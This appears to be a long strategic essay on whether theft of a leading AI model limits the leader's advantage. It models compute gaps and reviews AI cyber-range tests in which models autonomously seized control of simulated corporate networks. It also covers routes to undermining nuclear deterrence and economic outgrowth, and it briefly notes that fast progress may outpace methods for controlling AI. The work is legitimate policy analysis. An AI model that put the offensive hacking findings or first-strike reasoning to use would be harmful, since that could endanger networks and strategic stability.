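The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a rival steals the leader's newest model and puts it to work at once, so both sides start level. The leader has five times the rival's compute and progresses at ten times the recent rate. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, the rival progresses at 10/√5, or about 4.5, times the recent rate.

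After six months the leader has made 5 years of progress and the rival about 2.2, so a gap of 2.8 years has reopened. More generally:

gap = *s* × *τ* × (1 − *c*^(−*a*))

Here *s* is the leader's speed relative to the recent rate, *τ* is the time in years since the two sides were level, *c* is the leader's compute divided by the rival's, and *a* is the exponent, which measures how strongly research speed depends on compute. If *a* is 0, extra chips don't help, and if *a* is 1, doubling the chips doubles the speed.

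| Exponent | Gap after six months, leader has 2 times the compute | 5 times | 11 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.5 | 1.5 years | 2.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.75 | 2.0 years | 3.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 1 | 2.5 years | 4.0 years | 4.5 years |

Nobody knows the right exponent. Researchers told Davidson and Houlden's interviewers that working with a tenth of the compute would slow them by only 40%, which implies an exponent of about 0.22. But they were describing labs staffed by human researchers, and full automation would raise the exponent.

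The speed of progress matters at least as much. If the leader moved at twice the recent rate, METR's central estimate for Anthropic, and had five times the thief's compute, an exponent of 0.5 would imply a gap after six months of just over half a year of progress at the recent rate. A compute advantage reopens a large gap within months only if AI has already made research much faster than it is today.

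After six months in the main example, the rival is where the leader was 3.3 months earlier, but at its own speed it would need another 7.4 months to reach the leader's current position. Measuring the lead by how long ago the leader was at the rival's level would therefore understate it.

If the rival stole a new copy every six months after the first and could use each one immediately, the gap would return to zero with each theft and grow to 2.8 years of progress before the next. The gap would range from 0.8 to 3.6 years if the rival needed a month to absorb each copy, and from 3.3 to 6.1 years if it needed four months. The four-month case assumes that the rival keeps doing research with its old copy while it prepares the new one.

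At these speeds, a rival that steals regularly but is slow to use what it steals can be further behind than one that steals once and uses the copy immediately. A leader that can't prevent theft could therefore still gain a lot by making the stolen copy hard to use, for example by designing the model to run well only on the leader's own chips. But a stolen model that is good at engineering would help the thief overcome such obstacles.

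### How theft could equalise after all

A theft gives the rival faster research as well as a better model. Suppose that without the theft, the rival's own AI would let it progress at twice the recent rate. Even if it started level with the leader, it would be 4 years of progress behind after six months. With the stolen copy, it would be 2.8 years behind. If it also pooled its chips, so that the leader had only twice its compute, the gap would be 1.5 years.

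A thief also saves the compute needed to train a comparable model and can use it for research instead. Stealing the weights lets a company skip more trial and error than imitating the model does. Elbaum argues that imitation already lets Chinese companies skip much of this expensive work, so chip restrictions alone can't preserve the American lead.

Efficiency gains also help the thief, because a model that needs a tenth of the chips per copy lets the thief run ten times as many copies. Anthropic correctly answers that the leader gets the same multiple, so the ratio of compute stays at five to one. But if the extra copies bring diminishing returns, the exponent falls, and having more copies gives the leader less of an advantage.

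The leader may also run out of easy progress first. *AI 2027* gives the example of a company whose research suddenly goes 100 times as fast. The cost of training a given model might halve five to ten times over a few weeks or months, then stop falling because the company had used up the improvements available to it. A slower rival would reach the same limit later and catch up. In the main example, if the leader's progress stopped after six months, the rival would catch up 7.4 months later without stealing anything more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a related argument by Brundage and Werner (2025) that diminishing returns to compute and data make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it.

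Finally, a leading company that serves hundreds of millions of people has to use much of its compute to answer them, whereas a secret state project can use almost all of its chips for research. If a leader with five times its rival's compute used 60% of it on customers, its advantage in research compute would fall to two to one. It could stop serving customers when the race became urgent, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its next chips.

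## Does the advantage come from the gap or from crossing a threshold?

A lead of several years of AI progress matters only if it gives the leader power over its rival, and writers disagree about how that would happen. Some think the power comes from being far ahead. Others think certain abilities change the balance as soon as one side has them, so a leader could win with a very small lead if it has such an ability and its rival doesn't yet. Theft affects the leader differently in each case.

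### Being far enough ahead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum divide AI progress into capability levels, with today's frontier at level 1. Supporters of a race seem to believe that at some level N, AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone with weaker AI, even a rival at level N−1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single level makes that much difference. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

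In a 2023 paper, Ding and Dafoe studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that AI would quickly lead to military dominance. On this account, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has advanced too slowly for better AI to produce them quickly.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) write in *The Manhattan Trap*, which also argues against racing, that "advantage is necessarily relative". If AI improves military power gradually, other states can keep rough parity through their own projects. They think the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage only if its military power grew extremely fast or in a sudden leap, and it could also undermine nuclear deterrence.

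The ladder has no units, so it is hard to apply. If each new frontier model, released every four to six months, counts as one level, a six-month lead at the recent pace equals one level or slightly more. At ten times that pace, it equals five years of progress, or 10 to 15 levels, which is close to the gap that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think might be decisive. Their argument is therefore strong while progress is slow and much weaker in an intelligence explosion.

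### Abilities that matter as soon as they exist

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* takes the opposing view that superintelligence, if possible, would be a decisive advantage in the same sense as nuclear weapons. If America has nuclear weapons and is willing to use them, and Russia has none, America wins every conflict, however close Russia is to building its own. The post gives an example in which the United States is on track to get superintelligence three months before China. The United States then has a strong incentive to use its advantage at once, and China has a strong incentive to do something drastic first.

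Some AI companies already define dangerous abilities in this absolute way. OpenAI's "Critical" rating in cybersecurity, for example, doesn't depend on what any rival can do. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

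Automating AI research and locating hidden weapons could be other such abilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI-based intelligence could make it much easier to find an opponent's missiles and submarines. That example fits poorly with their ladder. A state that can find nine of its rival's ten submarines still has to fear the tenth, but a slightly better AI might remove that threat by finding it too.

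However, most thresholds also depend on how well the rival can respond. Whether a model can break into "almost any" network depends on how well people have protected those networks, and a rival with good AI of its own can protect them better. An ability depends least on the rival's response when its target can't adapt quickly. Software engineers can fix a program in days, but a navy needs years to build quieter submarines.

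### What a theft changes

The rival in the earlier example steals the leader's newest model every six months and runs a copy between four and ten months old. If AI progresses at the recent rate, the gap stays small, so the rival is safe if only the gap matters.

If a threshold matters, the leader has an ability its rival lacks for those four to ten months. The leader wins if it uses that time to do something the rival can't reverse even after gaining the same ability. Otherwise the rival's copy restores the balance. Faster research may produce more abilities within this period, but it doesn't lengthen it.

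The date of the theft also matters more if the advantage comes from crossing a threshold. A spy who copies the weights a week before the leader finishes the version that crosses it gets a strong model without the decisive ability. Unless the rival can develop that ability itself, it has to wait for another chance to steal the weights. The theft lag should therefore start on the day the leader gains the ability.

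What a copy restores depends on the ability:

| Ability | What the leader could do while only it has the ability | What the rival gets from a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in almost any network | Break into the rival's systems and steal its secrets | The means to find and fix its flaws, but the secrets are gone |
| Automating AI research | Make months of faster progress | The same AI researchers, but fewer of them if it has fewer chips |
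| Locating hidden missiles | Destroy them, or threaten to | The means to find the leader's missiles, but its own are no better hidden |
| Designing a weapon that nobody can defend against | Use it, or threaten to | The same weapon, but no protection from it |

Only the first ability clearly helps the rival protect itself. With research automation, the advantage again depends on the gap, because the leader keeps whatever progress it made in the meantime. The other two let the rival threaten the leader in return, which helps only if the leader hasn't already struck.

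Theft of such a weapon could also endanger the leader. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of AI that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one, so being ahead gives little protection in such a field. The paper adds that the balance between attack and defence may be especially decisive in fields where AI is close to the best possible performance, because the leader then has little or no advantage in quality.

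### When both sides have the ability

Some abilities help the attacker when few people have them and the defender when both sides have plenty. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that when both sides invest more in ground invasions and in one kind of cyberattack, the growth first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

An attacker can go round a wall that covers only half of a border, so finishing the wall far more than doubles its value. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention the Maginot Line, which France didn't extend along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. They think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

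Their model of cyberattacks concerns software flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose that a system has *N* flaws, that the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and fixes *D*, and that neither side's discoveries depend on the other's. The expected number of flaws the attacker can use is then

usable flaws = *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

With ten flaws in the system and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

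| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

If the leader's model finds eight flaws in the rival's software and the rival's older model finds two, the leader can use 6.4 of them. If the rival steals the leader's model and also finds eight, the leader can use only 1.6.

The real fall might be larger. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that the defender gains when both sides tend to find the same flaws, and suggested that highly optimised tools might make this more common. Two copies of the same model should find the same flaws more often than most pairs of tools. If they found all the same flaws, the attacker would have none left to use. Stealing the model would therefore do more to end a hacking advantage than building a different model that was equally good.

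All this assumes that the rival gets the copy before the leader has used the flaws, because fixing a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already come in through it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought missile attacks on a warship were probably an exception. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. On average, two missiles hit if ten meet ten interceptors, and twenty hit if a hundred meet a hundred. The defender could reverse this trend only by filling the air with interceptors, which would get in each other's way. They were far from certain, but thought defence against drone swarms might eventually work better, because drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

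They said automating the search for software flaws would have an ambiguous effect in the short term, and expected defenders to win in the long run only if they could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) is less optimistic. It compares how much each side gains from an extra unit of AI. In its model, the defender's use of AI raises the attacker's return on AI, so a defender that starts with an advantage can lose some of it by investing more.

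*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side the balance favours overall is probably not very useful, since people use the term "offense-defense balance" for relative spending, the extent of damage, vulnerability to coercion and several other things. To judge whether theft limits the leader's advantage, it is enough to ask whether a rival with the same model can undo what the leader has done.

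The answer may differ between parts of a country. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) considers organisations that trail in cybersecurity, which may be unable to make the high investment that favours defence. A state that stole the best hacking model might use it to secure its military networks in weeks, while thousands of its hospitals, power companies and local governments had not used it at all.

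Recent events fit both halves of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Another NCSC official thought AI favoured attackers because defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). As of September, experts had seen record numbers of fixes and no comparable rise in attacks.

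By late November, the UK's cyber agency had observed a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). If that is typical, many defenders struggle more to fix known flaws than to find new ones, and a stolen copy of a model would help them less than the formula suggests.

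### From never to every time

The threshold view is more plausible if AI abilities can arrive abruptly. The best recent evidence that they can comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models beat the hardest range the institute had built.

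*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path planted for the model to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

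| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The NCSC considered the result serious enough to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

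Even the median cost is within the $1,000 budget that RAND's scale gives to amateurs.

### How abrupt was it?

A test that records only success or failure can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which must work, and a model is equally likely to complete each one. At 90% per step, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time, compared with 19% of the time at 95% per step and about 73% at 99%.

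AISI's earlier range, which imitates a small and weakly defended company, has 32 steps. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI found that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, which never finished.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also compared the two OpenAI models between which the jump on Zero Energy occurred, using tasks on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy tasks, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any at the top level, Elite. The difficulty grading is evidently rough, since Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones. These are large gains for one generation, but they are improvements along a range rather than the crossing of a threshold.

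A smooth rise in skill can still have threshold effects. If the newest model breaks into a rival's network every time and the previous one never did, the rival has a new problem, even if the newest model is only somewhat more reliable overall. Abrupt success in a test is therefore better evidence for the threshold view than one would conclude from Irregular's graded scores, provided the test resembles the real target.

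### Would it work against a defended state?

According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI's technical report lists several ways Zero Energy differed from a state's defences.

The most important caveat is that the network ran automatic protection software but had no security team watching it, and neither people nor AI responded to the attack. The median run lasted 15 hours for the newer model and nearly two days for the older one, so a competent team would have had time to notice and cut the intruder off.

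A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models more access than AISI intended, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Some standard Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the security fixes released since September 2026.

AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, but this shouldn't reassure a rival state, because a government using its own model would presumably do the same. AISI noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model might have improved the results, and a state would have all of these.

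The test's design also matters for the relative view, where the question is whether a state at level N on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's ladder can overwhelm a state at level N−1. AISI tested a level N attacker against a network that no AI was defending. A closer test would have let GPT-5.6 Sol search the network for flaws, fix them and watch for intruders before GPT-6 Astra attacked. If Astra still won every time, that would be evidence that a one-generation lead can be enough.

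Even that would be far from a decisive advantage. The models had one narrow goal on one small network. To dominate a state through hacking, a leader would have to disable many military and government systems at about the same time, including some with no outside connection, and keep them disabled while the rival's engineers tried to rebuild them. The rival could also respond with missiles, including nuclear ones.

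The result does suggest that a leader could seriously damage an unprepared rival, or steal a great deal from it, before the rival had an equally good model. How long that period would last is unclear. OpenAI soon caught up with Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 also completed the weakly defended range, and that AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, rivals that catch up in general ability will tend to gain hacking ability without trying.

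Chinese models may take longer. AISI warned that the shrinking lag it measured for open-weight models did not predict whether they would repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in July, still well short of Mythos's 22 in April. A thief who stole Mythos's weights in April would have had its capabilities immediately.

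## Could months be enough against a nuclear-armed rival?

A state that has lost control of its computer networks still has its nuclear missiles. A lead in AI is therefore decisive against China or Russia only if the leader can remove the nuclear threat or make it irrelevant. The time this takes is part of *T*, the time to irreversibility. Published estimates range from a few months to about a decade.

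### What nuclear weapons change

Second-strike capability is a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack of its own. The larger nuclear powers protect it by spreading their weapons among submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hardened silos. As long as enough of these weapons would survive a first strike, launching one is suicidal.

The political scientist James Fearon explains how nuclear weapons changed conflict between great powers in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a war. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about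 the outcome. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. It has kept building them even though America has thousands more.

An AI leader could therefore have a far richer economy and far better conventional forces and still be unable to occupy a nuclear-armed rival or coerce it on anything the rival considered vital. Fearon thinks that better conventional weapons would mostly help in fights over marginal territory.

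Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment wrote the Foreign Affairs essay *The end of mutual assured destruction?* and discussed it with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. Lalwani described three ways a state could take away a rival's second strike. It could destroy all of the rival's weapons before they were launched, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the networks that carry the order to launch. Or it could build missile defences good enough that the rival's surviving weapons no longer deterred it.

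### The case that it could be quick

Aschenbrenner is the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence could do all this. His main historical comparison, the Gulf War, doesn't support that view for a nuclear-armed rival, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks, and won the ground war in 100 hours.

But he also thought it likely that superintelligence would let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. He expected better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones to sabotage weapons behind enemy lines, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He allowed for entirely new inventions, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely. Amadori and colleagues found that other supporters of the dominance doctrine have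 similar expectations and think the leader could neutralise any adversary with little or no loss to itself.

Aschenbrenner linked complete dominance to a lead of "a couple years". In a narrower case for a lead of months, he suggested that the first superintelligent systems might be enough on their own, through hacking that shuts down the rival's military, drone swarms that threaten its leaders, or engineered diseases. Of these, only the hacking would directly stop a nuclear launch. Threatening a rival's leaders and population while it still has its missiles gives it a reason to launch them.

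Missile defence has to be far more reliable against nuclear warheads than against conventional ones. As evidence of what better technology can do, Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99%. That is an excellent result against conventional warheads, but if the missiles had been nuclear, three would have got through.

RAND has treated the possibility of a sudden breakthrough more cautiously. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon" with a significant first-mover advantage. His example was a cyberattack so effective that the rival could not launch one in return. The attack would not affect the rival's missiles, and he expected it to disrupt the military balance "in key theaters", which is well short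 of world domination. According to NSI's 2025 summary of a talk he gave that June, another possible wonder weapon was a tool that accurately predicts how complex situations will turn out, and neither weapon existed yet.

Fearon doubts that the prediction tool is possible. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, even the most intelligent machine cannot predict the choice, because it lacks the necessary information.

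Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive military advantage: undermining nuclear deterrence and making a very fast or sudden leap in military power. They take both from the case for racing and ask what else would follow if the conditions held, without claiming that either will be met.

### Why destroying most of the weapons is not enough

Suppose an attacker has to destroy *n* weapons and has the same independent chance *p* of destroying each one. The chance that none survives is

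P(none survives) = *p*^*n*

| Chance of destroying each weapon | 10 weapons | 50 weapons | 200 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An attacker that is 99% reliable against each of 200 launchers would still probably miss at least one. Missing a submarine would be worse, because one boat could carry as many as 200 warheads, Winter-Levy told Rodriguez. If that submarine survived and fired all 200, a missile defence that stopped 99% of them would let two through on average.

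The formula assumes that the failures are unrelated, but they wouldn't be. A decoy that fools the attacker's sensors once will probably fool them everywhere, while a detection method that works might find nearly everything. A real attacker could therefore do much better or much worse than the table suggests, and has no good way to find out which before attacking.

Nobody can rehearse a first strike on the real target. Fearon contrasts this with running a national air traffic system, which is also very complicated but can be tested and corrected. AI could build better simulations, but there would be no data from real nuclear wars to check them against. Fearon doesn't see how AI could reliably estimate the odds of success when thousands of uncertain steps all have to work. Lalwani imagined someone telling the president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where every Chinese nuclear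 weapon was, and asked whether he would believe it and, if so, whether he would stake American cities on it.

Some leaders might accept worse odds than today's leaders would. Fearon thinks a calculated first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. A better chance of a successful first strike makes such a crisis more dangerous, even if it never gives anyone a reason to attack outside one.

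### What software alone could do

Hacking and data analysis need little construction, so they are the likeliest routes to work within months.

A country's command bunkers may be hundreds of metres underground, but the networks that connect its leaders to their weapons are easier to reach. Rodriguez's guests thought cyberattacks might be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. AI models have recently gone from never solving Britain's hardest hacking test network to always solving it, which makes this more credible than it was when they spoke.

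Nuclear command systems are much harder targets than that test network. Fearon notes that states already isolate them from other networks to a significant degree, could isolate them further, and could combine strong encryption with random codes printed on paper. He also thinks that any disruption to command systems would be temporary. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored the connection, which brings back all the difficulties of a physical first strike.

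The other software route is to find the weapons using data the leader already has. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the United States probably collects far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. AI is well suited to finding mobile missile launchers because armies parade them in public, which provides pictures for training. Winter-Levy thought AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search.

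This route would also be hard for the rival to notice. New sensors across an ocean or a huge missile defence would be visible for years before they worked, but better software for analysing existing data could be put into use overnight inside a secure building. If AI progress produces military advantage faster than other states can adapt, Winter-Levy expects "windows of vulnerability", in which a rival's weapons are less secure than it believes.

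Once the rival suspected a problem, its remedies could be cheap. Lalwani mentioned netting over roads and decoy launchers. Launchers could also drive faster, which would greatly enlarge the area where each might be. None of this requires AI as good as the leader's. Fearon adds that a state could move missile submarines into a large lake, such as Lake Baikal in Russia, where the other side's submarine hunters couldn't reach them.

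Submarines at sea are a harder target. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. Software can extract more information from faint signals, but only if the sensors are already in the right place. Fearon cites a stronger claim by Edward Geist, who wrote a 2023 book on AI and nuclear war. Geist argues that combining all the sensor data for a perfect first strike may be too hard for any computer, and that the defender can make it harder by adding decoys.

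A lead of months might therefore be enough to make a rival's nuclear forces less safe, but it is much less likely to give the leader confidence that no weapon would survive.

### What would have to be built

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) is the newest detailed case that AI could end nuclear deterrence. Pimpale argues that a perfect first strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. An attacker would need large fleets of satellites and underwater drones to track submarines and launchers, very accurate missiles, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, and an AI leader could build all of these at once.

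He expects accurate missiles to weaken the moral barrier too. They can carry much smaller warheads, which could cut the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands.

Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, meaning how much one side must spend to cancel what the other side spends. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. He then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, which would make defence ten times cheaper than attack.

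However, that is a hundredfold fall, and he forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the outcome would depend on which side could spend more.

Even the tenfold figure is ambitious. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28% to 48% of their spending and administration 21% or 22%, leaving 31% to 51% for making and launching the products. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would still be between a third and a half of what they were. To reach a tenth, manufacturing would also have to become three to five times cheaper. That may be possible, since the price of bought-in parts includes a lot of engineering labour. For example, he says an instrument that satellites use for navigation can cost over $100,000, although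 its components may cost only a few thousand.

Theft could undermine this argument, which assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. If the rival steals the same AI and can use it equally well, its missiles also become ten times cheaper, and an interceptor once again costs ten times as much as the missile it stops. A leader that needs until the mid-2030s would have to prevent this for eight or nine years.

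A thought experiment in an OpenAI paper on international security is more encouraging for the leader. It supposes that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the science would have reached the level otherwise expected in 2130, about fifty years after the last of America's new Columbia-class submarines is due to retire. Navies plan fleets over decades and cannot redesign them that quickly.

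At the same pace, a ten-month head start would be worth about eight years of research on sensors. But a country that learned how to find submarines would still have to deploy the equipment in every ocean. The United States plans to launch its first satellite for a global radar-tracking network in 2028, and would then need many more.

### A rival that sees it coming

Katzke and Futerman argue that if the leader pulled away only gradually, the states falling behind would see that they were going to lose and could spy or use force long before that happened.

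They describe a dilemma for a country that tries to reach superintelligence first. Its rivals may keep up if their spies can get into the project, but if the spies can't, the rivals may attack it instead, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

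So the theft cap may help keep the peace. A state that expects to steal the leader's model within a year has less reason to bomb its data centres. Perfect security could remove the option of theft, and the leader would then lose some of the time it gained to the risk of attack. Katzke and Futerman doubt that the leader could avoid this risk by hiding the project, since its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would give it away.

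Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they expect very fast improvement to make losing control of the AI more likely. Control methods that work for one generation of AI may fail for a much more capable one, and there would be little time to develop better methods.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that merely believing a rival can find its weapons may push a nuclear state towards launching at the first ambiguous warning, even if the rival cannot yet find them. To reduce such dangers, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on making its AI industry harder to disrupt and on countering AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first.

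### Three feedback loops

A leader might also grow so much richer than its rival that it would never need to attack, which would make the rival's arsenal irrelevant. This depends on how quickly AI can expand the physical economy, starting with the supply of chips.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more chip factories, along with the mines and machines that supply them.

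| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it can sustain acceleration by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, less for smaller improvements | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make the new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

They call the percentages very rough, and the figures don't account for regulation or war. The slower loops are more likely to sustain themselves, partly because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots, whereas the easy ideas in software research may run out.

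A theft lag of six months is long enough for about two rounds of training but too short for a complete round of either chip loop. Davidson and colleagues estimate that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, would take about 12 months to produce as many AI chips as already exist. If a leader with five times its rival's chips expanded its stock at that rate for ten months while the rival added none, it would have about nine times as many, a larger advantage but hardly an irreversible one.

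However, the leader keeps what it has built even if its weights are stolen. The software loop is fast enough to run before the theft, but a thief can take what it produces. Chips are hard to steal, but producing them takes years.

The longer route may also favour a different country. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to happen in the United States, with power concentrated among the owners of chips and algorithms. They think an explosion through all three loops would be more likely to involve China and the Gulf states, which can build industry quickly. An American lead in software could therefore disappear during the industrial stage, even if nobody stole anything. AI might shorten the delays by finding faster construction methods, but the first factories would still have to be built at roughly today's pace.

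### Outgrowing the rest of the world

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines whether a country could gain a decisive advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Forethought calls its conclusions tentative.

The argument starts from the idea that once AI and robots can do all work, more output can buy more workers, who produce still more output. Growth then gets faster as an economy gets bigger. Forethought uses the equation

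Y(*t*) = Y₀ / (1 − *k*Y₀*t*)

Here Y₀ is the country's starting output, *t* is time in years and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. If *k* is the same for every country, the larger economy always grows faster, and its share of total output rises towards 100%.

Suppose a leading bloc has 60% of world output and everyone else, trading together, has 40%. If the leader's economy starts out growing at 30% a year, the others start at 20%. The leader's share rises to only 62.5% after ten months and reaches 90% after a little over three years. If the leader starts at 10% a year, reaching 90% takes more than nine years. To reach 90% in ten months, it would have to start at about 113% a year.

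The United States produces about a quarter of world output today, not 60%, and other countries could outgrow it by trading with each other. Forethought thinks that leading in AI could raise the American share above half, pointing to the eightfold rise in Britain's share during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

The most serious objection is that countries behind the frontier can copy inventions without repeating the research, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Forethought concludes that a leader probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. American companies would resist this because they would want to sell AI services abroad. If they did, much of the new machinery would be in foreign factories, in Germany for example, because many of the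 workers and existing machines are there.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected much less copying, because AI-run research would leave few people for a foreign government to recruit. The commenter thought a head start of years would definitely be enough and that months might be. The point about leaks from employees is reasonable, but the argument also requires the leader's AI to be good enough to keep hackers out, and the theft cap is based on the opposite assumption.

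Greater wealth doesn't remove a rival's nuclear deterrent either. By Fearon's account of North Korea, a rival with 1% of world output could still deter an invasion. The richer country would have to spend some of its wealth on defences good enough to remove the threat, or accept an independent but unimportant enemy. Accepting that enemy would fall short of Bostrom's standard of complete world domination.

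### How long armies take to change

Past technologies suggest that military use would add further delay. Ding and Dafoe's 2023 paper, *Engines of power*, mainly studied electricity and found that its effects on military strength were broad but delayed, and depended heavily on the civilian industry supporting the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman infer that if AI spreads the same way, a state need not be at the frontier to stay competitive. Mitre similarly told the Senate that adopting a technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first.

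AI could break this pattern because, unlike electricity, it could help design its own equipment and train engineers. Fearon still expects a gap between an idea and its use. Someone has to set up production, and an army has to settle thousands of small questions, many of them contested, about how to organise and train with the new equipment. AI can suggest answers, but generals, ministries and suppliers still have to agree on them.

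### How the routes compare with the theft lag

The table compares each route with the ten months of the running example, in which a rival steals the model after six months and takes four more to use it. The times run from when the leader has AI good enough to start, except for Pimpale's, which are dates.

| Route | Time range | Source | Does it fit within ten months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling command networks by hacking | Months, if there is a rapid intelligence explosion | Aschenbrenner for the speed, Fearon for the limits | The attack might, but its effect is temporary |
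| Finding weapons with existing data | Possibly months | Inferred from Winter-Levy's account | Partly, without near-certainty |
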